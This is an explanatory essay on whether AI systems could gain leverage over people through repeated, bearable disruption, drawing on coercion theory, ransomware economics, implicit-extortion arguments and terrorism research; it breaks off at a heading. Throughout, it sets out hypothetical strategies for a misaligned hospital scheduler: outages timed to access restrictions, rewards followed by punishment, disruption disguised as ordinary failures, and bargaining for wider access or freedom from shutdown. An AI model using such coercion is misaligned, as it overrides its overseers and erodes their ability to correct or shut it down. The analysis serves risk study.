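# Could AI systems gain leverage over people through repeated low-grade disruption?

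## What leverage without takeover means

Leverage without takeover is the idea that AI systems could win lasting concessions from people by causing repeated, bearable harm, while people can still overrule those systems. In a hypothetical case, a hospital group uses an AI system to schedule operations, and its IT department restricts which other systems that software can reach. Every few weeks, scheduling fails for half a day, and staff phone patients, cancel appointments and work from paper. Each time, the IT department lifts the restrictions to help with repairs, and scheduling recovers. After the fifth outage, the department does not restore the restrictions.

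Each of these outages is a low-grade disruption, meaning a harm, such as an outage, lost data or harassment, that a victim can survive but that leaves it worse off each time. Leaving the restrictions off is an accommodation, a change in what people do, pay or permit, made to reduce the disruption. Leverage is the ability to change someone's choice by controlling something that person wants to avoid. If the AI system controls whether the outages happen, it has leverage over the managers. The managers can still switch the software off, so the hospital is nowhere near a decisive takeover, an event after which people could no longer overrule or remove the AI systems concerned.

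In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking requires more strength than the opponent has, but a weaker party can sometimes make a stronger one give, because the victim only needs to have something to lose and be able to avoid losing it "by accommodation". Schelling added that the same harm can coerce people at one level of decision-making and not at another. German bombs in 1940 might frighten Londoners away from work, but for Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency and did not dictate policy. Outages in a hospital may likewise wear down the theatre managers long before they trouble the board, so whether the outages give an AI system leverage depends largely on which of them can lift the restrictions.

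### Three routes to the same concession

The most obvious route is for the AI system to send a message threatening that the outages will continue until it gets its access back. This is extortion, and it would be strong evidence that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The managers would at least know what they are dealing with, and they could call the vendor or the police.

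People can learn to avoid imposing restrictions without being threatened. If the scheduling fails when the restrictions are on and works when they are off, then after enough repetitions people stop imposing them, perhaps without ever deciding to. In *Implicit extortion*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the deliberate version, in which someone causes harm whenever the victim fails to act as wanted, so that the victim learns to comply without hearing a threat. Psychologists have described something similar in families. *Adult Maltese Women's Understanding of How Childhood Domestic Violence Has Impacted Their Relationships with Their Parents and Siblings* (2024) summarizes coercion theory, in which a parent scolds a child, the child behaves worse, and the parent backs off to get some quiet. The parent learns to give up and the child learns that misbehaving ends the scolding, though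 neither planned it. An AI system trained with rewards for results could in principle acquire the same habit, if wider access tended to follow disruption and better results tended to follow wider access.

Fatigue can lead people to make the concession even when the harm has no aim behind it. Suppose the restrictions block a database that the scheduler needs, and the scheduler crashes. The managers tire of the crashes and leave the restrictions off, which gives the AI system the same access that a threat would have won. An engineer could often tell whether the crashes were deliberate by repairing the fault and restoring the restrictions. This would fix an ordinary bug, but a system seeking access would have to fail in some other way. Few managers will want to run that test on a working hospital. Fatigue also doesn't always lead people to give in. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more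 common than commonly advised* (2026), a quarterly report from a firm that helps victims of cyber extortion, describes companies so tired of repeated data thefts that they see little use in dealing with the thieves.

Unintended harm of this kind fits a wider idea that people could lose control gradually, as small changes add up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states "without any coordinated power-seeking" as AI replaces human labour and judgement. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, an abrupt large-scale catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

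### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence aims to stop someone from acting, while compellence uses threats or harm to make someone act. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, for want of a better one. He thought a deterrent threat could sit idle, like a minefield that nobody crosses, but that compelling someone usually requires starting the punishment and continuing it "until the other acts, rather than if he acts". The harm must therefore be something one can both keep up and call off.

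Schelling's example of a landlord who wants a tenant to leave comes close to low-grade disruption. The landlord turns off the water and electricity and waits. The pressure builds slowly and avoids provoking the violent response that a forced eviction might bring.

The hospital case involves both compellence and deterrence. The outages first push the managers to remove the restrictions, which is compellence. The memory of the outages then discourages anyone from reimposing them, which is deterrence, even if the AI system does nothing further. The concession can therefore outlast the outages, at least until new managers arrive who do not remember them or do not believe they would return.

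### How ransomware works as a business

Ransomware is software that locks or steals an organization's data so that attackers can demand payment. The attackers are human criminals, so past attacks are evidence of how victims behave under pressure, not of what AI systems would do.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) explained in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023) that most attackers get in through whatever opening they find, such as an unpatched server, a weak password or a login that a broker sells for a few thousand dollars. An operator commonly writes the ransomware and leases it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks.

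The affiliate then encrypts the victim's files, copies them, or does both. Copying the files, known as data exfiltration, lets the attacker threaten to publish them. NCSC and NCA observed that criminals choose whichever method seems more likely to get them paid. They lock the systems of logistics companies, which cannot operate without their data, and prefer theft alone against health services, where patients' privacy is at stake. Locking a hospital's data can still do great damage. After the attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021, staff lost access to appointment data, and in some cases surgeons went looking for patients who had already had their operations.

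*Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) describes what usually happens next, when the attackers demand payment. The victim finds a ransom note and, if it is considering paying, typically hires a negotiator, who talks to the attackers through a channel they choose, often a payment portal on their own site. If the victim agrees to pay, the negotiator arranges to buy cryptocurrency and sends it. The operator and the affiliate split the money, and the affiliate normally gets the larger share. Delay mostly hurts the victim, whose losses grow during the talks, and *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) builds its model of the bargaining around those growing losses.

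*Ransomware IR Model* (2025) advises victims who intend to pay to send part of the ransom first, have the attackers decrypt some critical files, and pay the rest only if that works. The victim is paying for a promise of recovery. It can test a decryption key, but it can't check that a thief has deleted a stolen file. Coveware recounts that when police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they found it had kept data it had promised to delete. A victim that pays may also still face re-extortion (a further demand by the same attacker) or repeat victimization (a further attack by the same attacker or another).

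Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, worked out why this makes money. If the attackers ask every victim for the same ransom *p*, and *Q(p)* victims are willing to pay that much, their profit is

(*p* − *c*) × *Q(p)* − *F*

where *c* is the cost of handling each payment and *F* is the fixed cost of the operation. A victim's willingness to pay depends on what the files are worth and on how far the victim trusts the criminals to return them. Attackers therefore do best to return the files of those who pay, unless doing so is very expensive.

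A higher ransom loses some payers but earns more from the rest, so the most profitable ransom can be one that most victims refuse. A low payment rate therefore does not by itself show that extortion has stopped being profitable. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues surveyed 149 people about the value of their own computer files and calculated that the most profitable ransom was about £950. Only around 10% would pay it, but it would bring in an expected £99 per victim, compared with about £60 for a ransom of £150, which over 40% would pay. The survey was small and the questions hypothetical, but recent totals fit the reasoning. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports figures from the research company Chainalysis showing that criminals took about $820 million in 2025, when only 28% of victims paid.

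Victims can reduce *Q(p)* by hardening, which means spending on backups, defences and spare capacity so that attacks succeed less often or do less damage. Someone with a fresh backup has no reason to pay to unlock their files, and each such person helps other potential victims by making the business a little less profitable for criminals. Governments can try to reduce *Q(p)* with a payment ban, a law that forbids some or all victims from paying a ransom.

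### From ransomware to AI systems

The parts of the business have rough counterparts in the hospital case.

| Part | Ransomware | AI system in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Attackers lock or steal data | Scheduling fails, then recovers |
| Demand | A note, then a negotiated price | Possibly none; staff infer it from the timing |
| Proof | Attackers decrypt sample files | Outages start and end with the restrictions |
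| Promise to stop | A key, or a pledge to delete data | Past recoveries, and perhaps a stated assurance |
| Payment | Cryptocurrency | Access, computing power or freedom from shutdown |

The harm from low-grade disruption is fairly similar to the harm from extortion by encryption. UMD INFO's *(Video) Sociotechnical Cybersecurity Speaker Series* (2023), the University of Maryland information school's summary of a talk on such extortion, points out that encryption lets an attacker reverse the damage instead of destroying what the victim values. An outage that the attacker can end at will is also reversible, but harassment and the publication of medical records can't be undone.

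Ransom payment rates are a poor guide to how often one persistent source of trouble would wear down one organization. A ransomware group attacks many victims and can tolerate nine refusals if the tenth victim pays enough, whereas the AI system in the example needs this particular hospital to give in. Copies of the same AI system in many hospitals would be more like a ransomware group, and they might even acquire a shared reputation if the hospitals shared their experiences.

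Payment is the weakest part of the comparison. Jun (2021), in *The Political Economy of Ransomware*, warned that even human hackers may come to want "something more than bitcoins", meaning political concessions. A standard argument about what an AI system would want, as Kasirzadeh explains it, is that very different final goals tend to share intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. On that argument, a misaligned AI would seek access, computing power or protection from shutdown, and would want money mainly as a means to them.

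A ransom leaves the victim poorer, but giving an AI system wider access may also leave the victim more exposed, because a scheduler that can reach more of the hospital's network can disrupt more of it. On the other hand, people can withdraw access later if they still control the permissions, whereas a victim can seldom recall a cryptocurrency payment. Freedom from shutdown is the most serious concession, since it gives up the remedy that made the others safe to grant. Paying a ransom also normally takes a deliberate decision by someone senior, while a restriction can lapse without anyone recording a loss. It seems quite possible that organizations would give up permissions more readily than money, but ransomware data cannot settle the question.

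### Three views of what would happen

Some think low-grade disruption would work because each concession would seem less bad than the next outage, so people would keep conceding. Others think it would fail or backfire, because repeated harm gives people a reason to harden their systems, refuse on principle, or get rid of the AI system responsible. Still others doubt that an AI system would resort to disruption, since one able to apply such pressure might do better by trading useful work for what it seeks, or by waiting for people to grant it more access voluntarily.

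These views differ partly over whether organizations pay whenever paying looks cheaper than resisting, whether paying brings any relief from further disruption, and whether a rule against paying holds up in the first serious outage. The history of ransomware answers these questions at least in part. It helps much less with whether any AI systems have behaved like the one in the hospital, what they could gain by trade or patience, and how much would be lost by removing one that thousands of appointments depend on.

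## The case that repeated disruption would win concessions

Those who expect low-grade disruption to work think most people would give in whenever refusing would leave them worse off than giving in. Some would do so knowingly, after comparing the two outcomes, while others would gradually start giving in because refusing keeps turning out badly.

### Learning to comply without hearing a threat

Christiano's *Implicit extortion* explains how a target could drift into compliance even if it never realizes that anyone is manipulating it. A manipulator wants the target to do something, such as make a payment or leak information, and responds each time it doesn't by doing something that hurts them both. The target sometimes complies and sometimes doesn't, learns that things go worse when it doesn't, and gradually complies more.

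Christiano worried mostly about AI systems as victims, especially those trained by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward. If someone demanded $100 a day and launched a cyberattack every day they weren't paid, a person would recognize extortion, but a simple learning algorithm might learn only that paying works best. Subtler versions could fool people too. If someone ran a grassroots smear campaign every time a company changed its product, the company might conclude that its customers hate change and leave the product alone. Christiano thought this could work on any organization that drops a practice because it has always gone badly, without knowing why it did.

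The manipulator pays for the damage only when the target refuses, so a target that has learned its lesson is cheap to keep in line. In Christiano's example, causing $150 of trouble costs the manipulator $500, which is a terrible rate. But the target has learned to pay and refuses only one time in ten, as an experiment. Over ten demands for $100, the manipulator collects $900, spends $500 on one punishment and keeps $400. The target is still better off paying $100 than losing $150. In general, Christiano estimated, the manipulator profits when

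payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > *ε*

Payment efficiency is what the manipulator gains for each dollar the target gives up, destructive efficiency is what the target loses for each dollar the manipulator spends on harm, and *ε* is the share of occasions on which the target refuses. In the example, 1 × 0.3 is greater than 0.1. The hospital's scheduling system might spend almost nothing to cause an outage that costs tens of thousands of dollars, which would make the left side very large. The system would mainly risk someone investigating and replacing it, which could be a large loss.

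The manipulator loses the most at the start, because a target that has not yet learned to comply often refuses. Christiano proposed starting with rewards. The manipulator sends $20 every time the target sends $10, slowly cuts the reward once paying has become a habit, and then phases in the punishment. In the hospital, the scheduler might at first work noticeably better whenever the IT department widened its access, and cause outages only later, when someone tried to take the access back. To the staff, this would look much like ordinary software that runs best with full permissions.

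Victims of extortion may not learn that giving in is a mistake. Giving in to a committed extortionist usually has the best immediate result, but being known to give in attracts more extortion. Christiano argued that this later harm arrives too late for a standard reinforcement learner to connect it with the decision to give in. People exploit a similar gap in time horizons when they treat infections. If bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic, doctors take extra trouble to wipe them out with another, which in effect punishes resistance over many bacterial generations. A hospital whose managers change jobs every few years may have a milder form of the same weakness when it deals with an AI system that plans further ahead.

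### Objections to implicit extortion

People have defences that simple algorithms lack. Christiano mentioned vindictiveness and the ability to reason explicitly about the downsides of giving in. But these defences help only people who notice what is happening.

One reader of the essay asked in a comment who would do the extorting, since training a victim seems to take about as much foresight as resisting the training. If reinforcement learners can't plan that far ahead, they can't extort anyone either. Christiano replied that others could, including humans, AI systems trained to imitate humans, and reinforcement learners whose rewards happen to encourage extortion. The reader then raised a more worrying possibility, that if developers can align only short-sighted AI systems while others can build far-sighted unaligned ones, influence would shift towards the unaligned systems. Christiano agreed,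 but thought it mattered more that extortion creates new grounds for conflict.

Christiano was less worried about the long run than this view requires. Christiano's essay said that implicit extortion should "wash out", since every agent can use it against every other. After the reader challenged this, Christiano made the weaker claim that it doesn't seem to have a big effect. Implicit extortion therefore gives AI systems lasting leverage only if they can use it more effectively than the people they deal with, for example because they are more patient or harder to catch.

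Another objection was that extortion is hard to tell apart from trade. Someone who says "pay me $5 or I won't give you this hamburger" is also saying that something bad will happen if you refuse. Christiano distinguished the two by whether you are better off when others expect you to pay, as with trading partners, or worse off, as with extortionists. The hospital gains from a reputation for giving honest suppliers the access they need for repairs, but it would lose from a reputation for dropping its restrictions after every outage.

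The objector was not persuaded and compared giving in to carrying an umbrella, which people also learn to do after going without has turned out badly. Christiano answered that rain falls whether or not people carry umbrellas, but people make threats because they expect a response. That seems right, but people who learn from bad outcomes will still learn to accommodate both. Managers who treat outages like weather will adapt to them without asking whether adapting brings more of them.

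### Whether people and AI agents give in

Another comment proposed testing the idea in a simple simulated world with two agents. One could make both lose 100 points, and the other could give up 10 points to give the first agent 100. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports related experiments, in which agents built on language models played repeated games against other agents that were learning during play. Through play alone, some agents steered what their opponents learned to maximize their own payoffs. In other games, they steered their opponents towards cooperation. So AI agents can already train one another, at least in small games.

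People are more stubborn. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what they were playing against. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Half the students faced extortionate programs, which cooperated just often enough to make full cooperation the student's most profitable response, while keeping the larger share of the gains. These programs earned more than their human opponents. But students cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate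 at all, though this cost them money.

The students resisted a fairly well-disguised form of exploitation, and more than half of all participants said that fairness had affected their choices, which counts against the idea that people learn compliance from incentives alone. Later experiments were more favorable to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found that extortion can earn more. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had a stronger position than their partners. In a treatment that allowed them to replace a partner, those who extorted earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1 cents, while those who did not extort earned 22.1 cents. In the hospital, the managers formally hold the power to replace the AI system, so this result helps the system only if replacing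 it is very hard.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people who tried to extort succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Elsewhere, the attempts made cooperation collapse. This finding may reconcile some of the results above.

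Coercion between AI agents carries a similar risk. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent told to coerce the other got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. But up to 44.7% of the runs ended with no meeting, the worst result for both sides. Coercion also had some effect on agents reviewing another agent's requests, though less than deception did. Because the researchers instructed agents to use coercion, the experiment cannot show how often agents would choose it.

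People can easily walk away from a failed negotiation over a meeting or a game played for cents, but a hospital has to keep scheduling operations. Those who expect disruption to work would say that people would therefore resist less outside the laboratory. Being unable to walk away would also give people far more reason to find out what was going wrong.

### What more capable AI systems could add

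In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) discuss coercion and extortion as one form of conflict that advanced AI could make worse. An AI system might threaten people directly, for example by revealing private information it had gathered through surveillance. It might also hack other AI systems that work for those people, to limit those systems' resources or abilities. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI improves cyberattacks faster than it improves defences, this kind of conflict could take fewer resources, become more widespread and perhaps be harder to detect. In Christiano's terms, attacks that take fewer resources raise destructive efficiency, and harder detection lowers the risk to the manipulator.

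They also discuss commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly. Ransomware, they note, works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. They suggest that an AI system could commit to erasing private information, which people cannot reliably do because they can't forget at will. Data thieves with that ability could make a believable promise to delete stolen files. Commitment would also make threats more dangerous, because a victim has less reason to hold out against an opponent that cannot back down.

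Reputation can give human criminals' threats some credibility. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues argue that attackers should refuse to bargain, because a discount for one victim leads every later victim to expect one. The refusal is believable only while new victims keep arriving, since an attacker facing its last victim would gain by settling for less. An AI system working in a single hospital would have no such supply of victims. Hammond and colleagues add that building a reputation for carrying out threats that also hurt the attacker requires the attacker to accept that harm and escape punishment afterwards. They think this may often be a poor strategy.

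### Whether to endure, concede or harden

Even a victim that understands what is happening may choose to give in. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital has 12 outages a year and each costs it $50,000. If the managers endure the outages, they lose $600,000 a year. Conceding what the AI system seems to need costs $200,000 a year, counting the extra security risk that wider access brings, and leaves two outages, for a total of $300,000. Hardening the hospital's systems costs $250,000 and leaves three outages, for a total of $400,000.

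| Choice | Direct cost | Outages left | Cost of outages | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endure | $0 | 12 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Concede | $200,000 | 2 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Harden | $250,000 | 3 | $150,000 | $400,000 |

Conceding is cheapest. To put this generally, let *h* be the harm from each outage, *n* the number of outages without any response, *m* the number left after conceding and *k* the number left after hardening. Let *C* and *D* be the direct costs of conceding and hardening. A victim that cares only about cost concedes when both of these hold:

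*C* + *mh* < *nh*

*C* + *mh* < *D* + *kh*

With the hospital's figures, conceding is better than hardening if *m* is below 4, and better than enduring if *m* is below 8. If the AI system keeps coming back and more than four outages a year continue, the managers should harden. A hospital without the money or staff to harden would keep conceding until outages reached eight a year. The managers have to guess *m* before they concede, as ransomware victims do when they pay.

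The AI system could also ask for more. With two outages left, the hospital would accept any concession costing less than $300,000 before it turned to hardening. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues use a standard bargaining model to show how much of such a sum a patient attacker could get. If each side's gain from a deal shrinks to a fraction *δ* of its value with every round of delay, the attacker's share is

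(1 − *δ*<sub>victim</sub>) / (1 − *δ*<sub>attacker</sub> × *δ*<sub>victim</sub>)

If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides, the attacker gets about 53% of what there is to gain. If the attacker loses only 1% a round while the victim still loses 10%, the attacker's share rises to about 92%. The model assumes that the attacker knows the victim's limit. It also leaves out pride, and Hernandez-Castro and colleagues point out that people often reject offers they consider unfair. An attacker would therefore do better to ask for somewhat less than the model allows.

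Budgeting one year at a time makes conceding look better than it is. Suppose the $250,000 buys defences that last two years. Hardening would then cost $550,000 over the two years, including the outages that still get through, while conceding twice would cost $600,000. But managers who compare only the current year's costs will see $300,000 for conceding and $400,000 for hardening each year, and concede both times.

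Small demands may not lead victims to strengthen their defenses. In *On the Economics of Ransomware*, Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) model organizations that decide how much to spend on backups before they know whether anyone will attack them. An organization pays any ransom up to *L*/*b*, where *L* measures the damage from losing data for good and *b* is the effort put into backups. If the ransom is low enough, the organization expects to pay and backs up only as much as it would without ransomware. An AI system that kept its demands modest might therefore face victims who never prepared for it. People in the model who give too little weight to future losses prepare even less.

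This arithmetic depends on the managers pricing the concession sensibly. If they see wider access as free, conceding appears to cost only $100,000, far less than refusing. If they see it as a step towards losing control of the system, they might refuse almost regardless of how much the disruption costs.

### Why sensible concessions can do collective harm

Other people benefit when a ransomware victim refuses to pay, and also when someone keeps backups. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues explain that each refusal lowers both the most profitable ransom to demand and the criminals' income. Economists call this a positive externality, a benefit to others that the person deciding has no financial reason to count. A victim who pays gets its files back but leaves future victims facing attackers who are richer and have more reason to continue.

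Suppose the hospital saves $100,000 by conceding instead of hardening its systems, but its example leads to three extra outages that cost other hospitals $150,000 in total. The hospitals as a group are worse off, even though conceding was the right choice for the first hospital's budget. If every hospital reasons this way, each will also suffer outages that the others' concessions encouraged.

The model by Laszka and colleagues produces the same pattern for backups. In simulations with 100 organizations, organizations that made their own choices backed up less than was best for the group. At some cost levels, coordinated backups would have made ransomware unprofitable and stopped the attacks. The shortfall remained even when the organizations gave future losses almost their full weight, so short-sightedness does not explain all of it. When backups were expensive enough, however, deterring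 the attacker was not worthwhile even for the group.

Attackers in the model also have limited effort to spend, so an attractive group of victims draws attacks away from everyone else. One group's readiness to pay might therefore protect another for a time. An AI system with copies already running in every hospital would not have to choose among them. If a developer trained the next version on results from many hospitals, and the wider access that some conceded after outages had led to better results, that version could even be more inclined to cause outages everywhere, including at hospitals that had never heard of those concessions.

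### Hiding among ordinary failures

Deliberate disruption would be safest for an AI system if people were already used to AI systems failing. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) expects that they will be. Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that failures in complex systems combine in ways nobody foresaw and, where the parts depend closely on one another, spread before anyone can work out what is wrong. Companies are now adding fast and unpredictable AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects frequent "normal AI accidents", most of them far from catastrophic.

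Jackson lists AI systems that disrupt infrastructure to gain power as a separate danger, and does not argue that they would hide their disruption among accidents. But some of the paper's observations suggest that they could. Many customers' AI systems may run in one data centre, where it is hard to identify the one causing trouble. In RAND's AI crisis exercises, difficulty establishing who or what was responsible has often hindered action. In a survey of companies already using AI, only one in five reported mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. At a company without them, a few extra outages a year might never lead to a proper investigation.

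Harm that looks accidental may not convey any demand. Suppose the hospital's scheduling fails once a month through ordinary faults, and the AI system adds one more failure a month while the restrictions are on. The hospital would expect about 12 failures in six months with restrictions and 6 in six months without them. Even if the restrictions made no difference, 12 or more of the 18 failures would fall in the restricted months about one time in eight. Busy managers would probably learn nothing from this. If the AI system instead added five failures a month, managers would soon notice the pattern, but an engineer would notice it too.

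Someone who expects disruption to work can reply that the pattern need not reveal its cause. The engineer would find that outages coincide with restrictions, but that would also happen if a restriction had innocently blocked access to a database. Staff could then learn to leave the restrictions off while misunderstanding why that helps. The reply seems sound for concessions that look like repairs, such as wider access or more computing power, but not for much else. A hospital would not start lobbying against an AI law because its scheduling kept failing. The system would have to ask for that explicitly, which would turn apparent accidents into open extortion. Staff may also simply conclude from repeated failures that they need a different scheduler.

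Frequent accidents also give organizations a reason to harden their systems, even if no one means them harm. Jackson recommends limiting what AI agents can reach and how fast they can act, and keeping manual procedures ready. He notes that most such measures work without establishing who caused an incident. If $100,000 of the hospital's hardening would have been worth buying anyway to protect against ordinary faults, then resisting the AI system adds only $150,000 in hardening costs. Including the three remaining outages, resisting costs $300,000, the same as conceding.

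## The case that disruption would fail or backfire

An AI system that can cause outages can hurt a hospital, but it gains leverage only if the outages change what the managers decide. People who expect disruption to fail think this step is where it usually fails. Harm also makes people angry and suspicious, so the system may end up with less access than if it had done nothing.

### What coercion requires

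Schelling thought that victims have to know what an attacker wants, and sometimes also what the attacker does not want. Complying has to bring relief, and it has to be less bad for them than the pain. *Coercion and Cyberspace* (Gomez, 2018) lists similar conditions for cyber operations: clear communication, credibility, reassurance, and a target that is better off giving in than resisting. The attacker therefore has to be able to continue the harm until the target complies, and the target has to believe that the harm will then stop.

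Leverage can fail if even one of these is missing. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is. The captive keeps quiet because both of them know that he can't reveal it if he is dead. The captain has a clear demand but no harm he can keep inflicting. An AI system that wiped all of a hospital's records would be in much the same position. Half-day outages avoid this problem because the hospital survives each one and can be disrupted again.

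Gomez points out that these conditions also depend on the target behaving rationally. People who misread the situation may resist when giving in would leave them better off, or do the reverse.

### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

People can obey a deterrent threat by staying where they are, but a demand for action can leave them unsure what to do. As Schelling explained in *The Art of Commitment*, "go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" barely specifies anything. A demand for action also needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance, and the deadline has to leave enough time to comply.

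A promise to stop is also harder to believe when a threat is meant to force a change rather than prevent one. If someone deters a neighbour from crossing a line, the neighbour can see every day that it is safe to stay behind it. But if they tell the neighbour to move back a mile, they can't easily show that they won't demand a second mile. Schelling thought showing this might take a long record of keeping one's word.

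Giving in is also more embarrassing, because other people can see it. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet government could hardly say that it had been about to remove its missiles anyway. Schelling also gives the example of Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's forces held with American support. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, used to say that the United States had no vital interest in the island but could not accept being forced to leave. Schelling suspected that almost everyone in America would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk the island, but more Chinese pressure only made the Americans more determined not to leave.

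A hospital board might react the same way to its scheduling software. It might approve wider access as routine maintenance, then refuse the same access once somebody describes it as a concession.

### The record of cyber operations between states

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) applied this kind of theory to cyber operations. Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, which describes a later article by Lonergan, reports that academic researchers see serious limits to coercion in cyberspace, largely because so much in cyberspace depends on secrecy and deception. Many American practitioners are more optimistic about using cyber coercion, and tend to overestimate how well adversaries could use it against them.

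The data support the academics' view. In the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen, Ryan Maness and two colleagues describe a dataset of 433 cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Concessions followed only 2.8% of these incidents, compared with 4.5% of the 266 incidents in an earlier version. Both percentages work out at about 12 concessions, so the 167 additional incidents seem to have added almost none.

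Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*, a critical review of a 2018 book by Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, quotes a similar result from 192 episodes, of which 5.7% led to an observable concession. The reviewer calls this way of putting it misleading. Treating every incident as a failed attempt at coercion is certainly a problem, because 61% of incidents in the larger dataset were espionage, and spies generally want information and prefer to go unnoticed. But the rate of concessions is still low when espionage is left out. About 168 incidents involved disruption or more serious damage, and even if all 12 concessions followed those, the rate would be only about 7%.

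These incidents were also mostly mild. Few reached five or six on the researchers' ten-point severity scale and none went higher, so the dataset is quite a good guide to how states respond to low-grade disruption. It is less reliable on secret concessions, because the researchers relied on public reports and a government that gave in quietly would have little reason to announce it.

Sometimes the target retaliates. Iran launched destructive cyber operations against Albania because it had hosted a conference with the MEK, an Iranian opposition group. According to the Modern War Institute article, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause and swiftly banned Iranian diplomats from the country.

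Writers for the security website War on the Rocks disagree about how well cyber operations work for coercion. One article argues that coercion is hard with any weapon, and that cyber operations are especially problematic but not uniquely limited. Another starts from the problem that "secrets cannot coerce", but argues that cyber coercion can still succeed under certain conditions.

### Whether terrorism wins concessions

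Researchers have studied terrorism in more depth than most other kinds of repeated harm tied to a demand, and they disagree about whether it works. It is an imperfect comparison to the hospital example because it is much more violent, and people probably react with more anger to killings than to cancelled appointments.

Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, examined the 42 policy objectives of 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations. Abrahms counted partial achievements as successes and credited terrorism with all of them, even where something else, such as a peace process, may have helped. The groups still achieved only three objectives, or 7%. Hezbollah drove first foreign peacekeepers and later Israeli forces out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won control of parts of Sri Lanka. Economic sanctions, which scholars generally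 consider a weak tool, succeeded 34% of the time in the leading study that Abrahms cites.

The size of the demand mattered. Groups that wanted territory succeeded in three cases out of eight, while groups that wanted to transform or destroy a country's political system failed in all 22. But Abrahms thought the choice of target mattered more. The groups behind all three successes mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets. Groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their objectives, whatever they demanded.

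Abrahms explains this with a theory from social psychology that people infer a person's goals from the effects of their actions. If a mother closes a door and the room goes quiet, her son concludes that she wanted quiet. If bombs kill civilians and spread fear, people conclude that the bombers want to destroy their society and see no point in compromising with them.

In September 1999, for example, three bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed 229 people, and most Russians blamed Chechen separatists. During the first Chechen war, Russians had preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one. After the bombings, they preferred fighting by a similar margin. A poll found that 71% still liked the idea of trading land for peace, but the bombings failed even with them because they no longer trusted the Chechens to keep to a deal. The reason they gave most often for this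 distrust was the terrorist attacks.

The list covers only groups that were still active after 2001, so it leaves out any that had already won and disbanded or had collapsed. Groups strong enough to fight an army may also succeed for reasons unrelated to sparing civilians. The 7% figure applies only to these groups and their main aims, not to violence in general.

Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, reached a more worrying conclusion by studying the victims' opinions. They used surveys of Jewish Israelis before six elections between 1988 and 2006, and compared how opinion changed in 18 subdistricts as the number of local deaths from attacks rose and fell. In simplified form, their model was

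support for territorial concessions = *aT* − *bT*² + other factors

where *T* is local deaths per head in the year before the election. With both *a* and *b* positive, support rises with the first attacks, peaks at *T* = *a*/2*b*, and falls below its starting level once *T* passes *a*/*b*. When they fitted a straight line instead, they found no effect at all.

Before the 2003 election, the attacks made the median person 4.2 percentage points more likely to support concessions. Support passed its peak and began to fall in only seven of 102 combinations of place and year, and Jerusalem in 2003 was the only case in which attacks left people less willing to concede than they would have been without any attacks. Attacks also made people more likely to vote for right-wing parties. Gould and Klor reconcile the two results by arguing that those parties had moved towards concessions.

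Abrahms measured whether organizations achieved their stated goals, while Gould and Klor measured whether attacks changed people's opinions. Attacks could shift opinion by four points without the group ever getting its state. Gould and Klor also compared places within the same year, so their method would not detect a hardening of opinion that was equal across Israel. Their study is good evidence that people living closer to the harm became more accommodating, but weaker evidence that the country as a whole did.

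The explanations are more alike than the papers' titles suggest. Gould and Klor mention models in which people first try to placate an attacker, then harden once they decide partial concessions will never be enough. Abrahms thinks something similar happened in Russia. In both accounts, people stop conceding when they start to believe the attacker wants far more than it is asking for.

### How an AI system would meet the conditions

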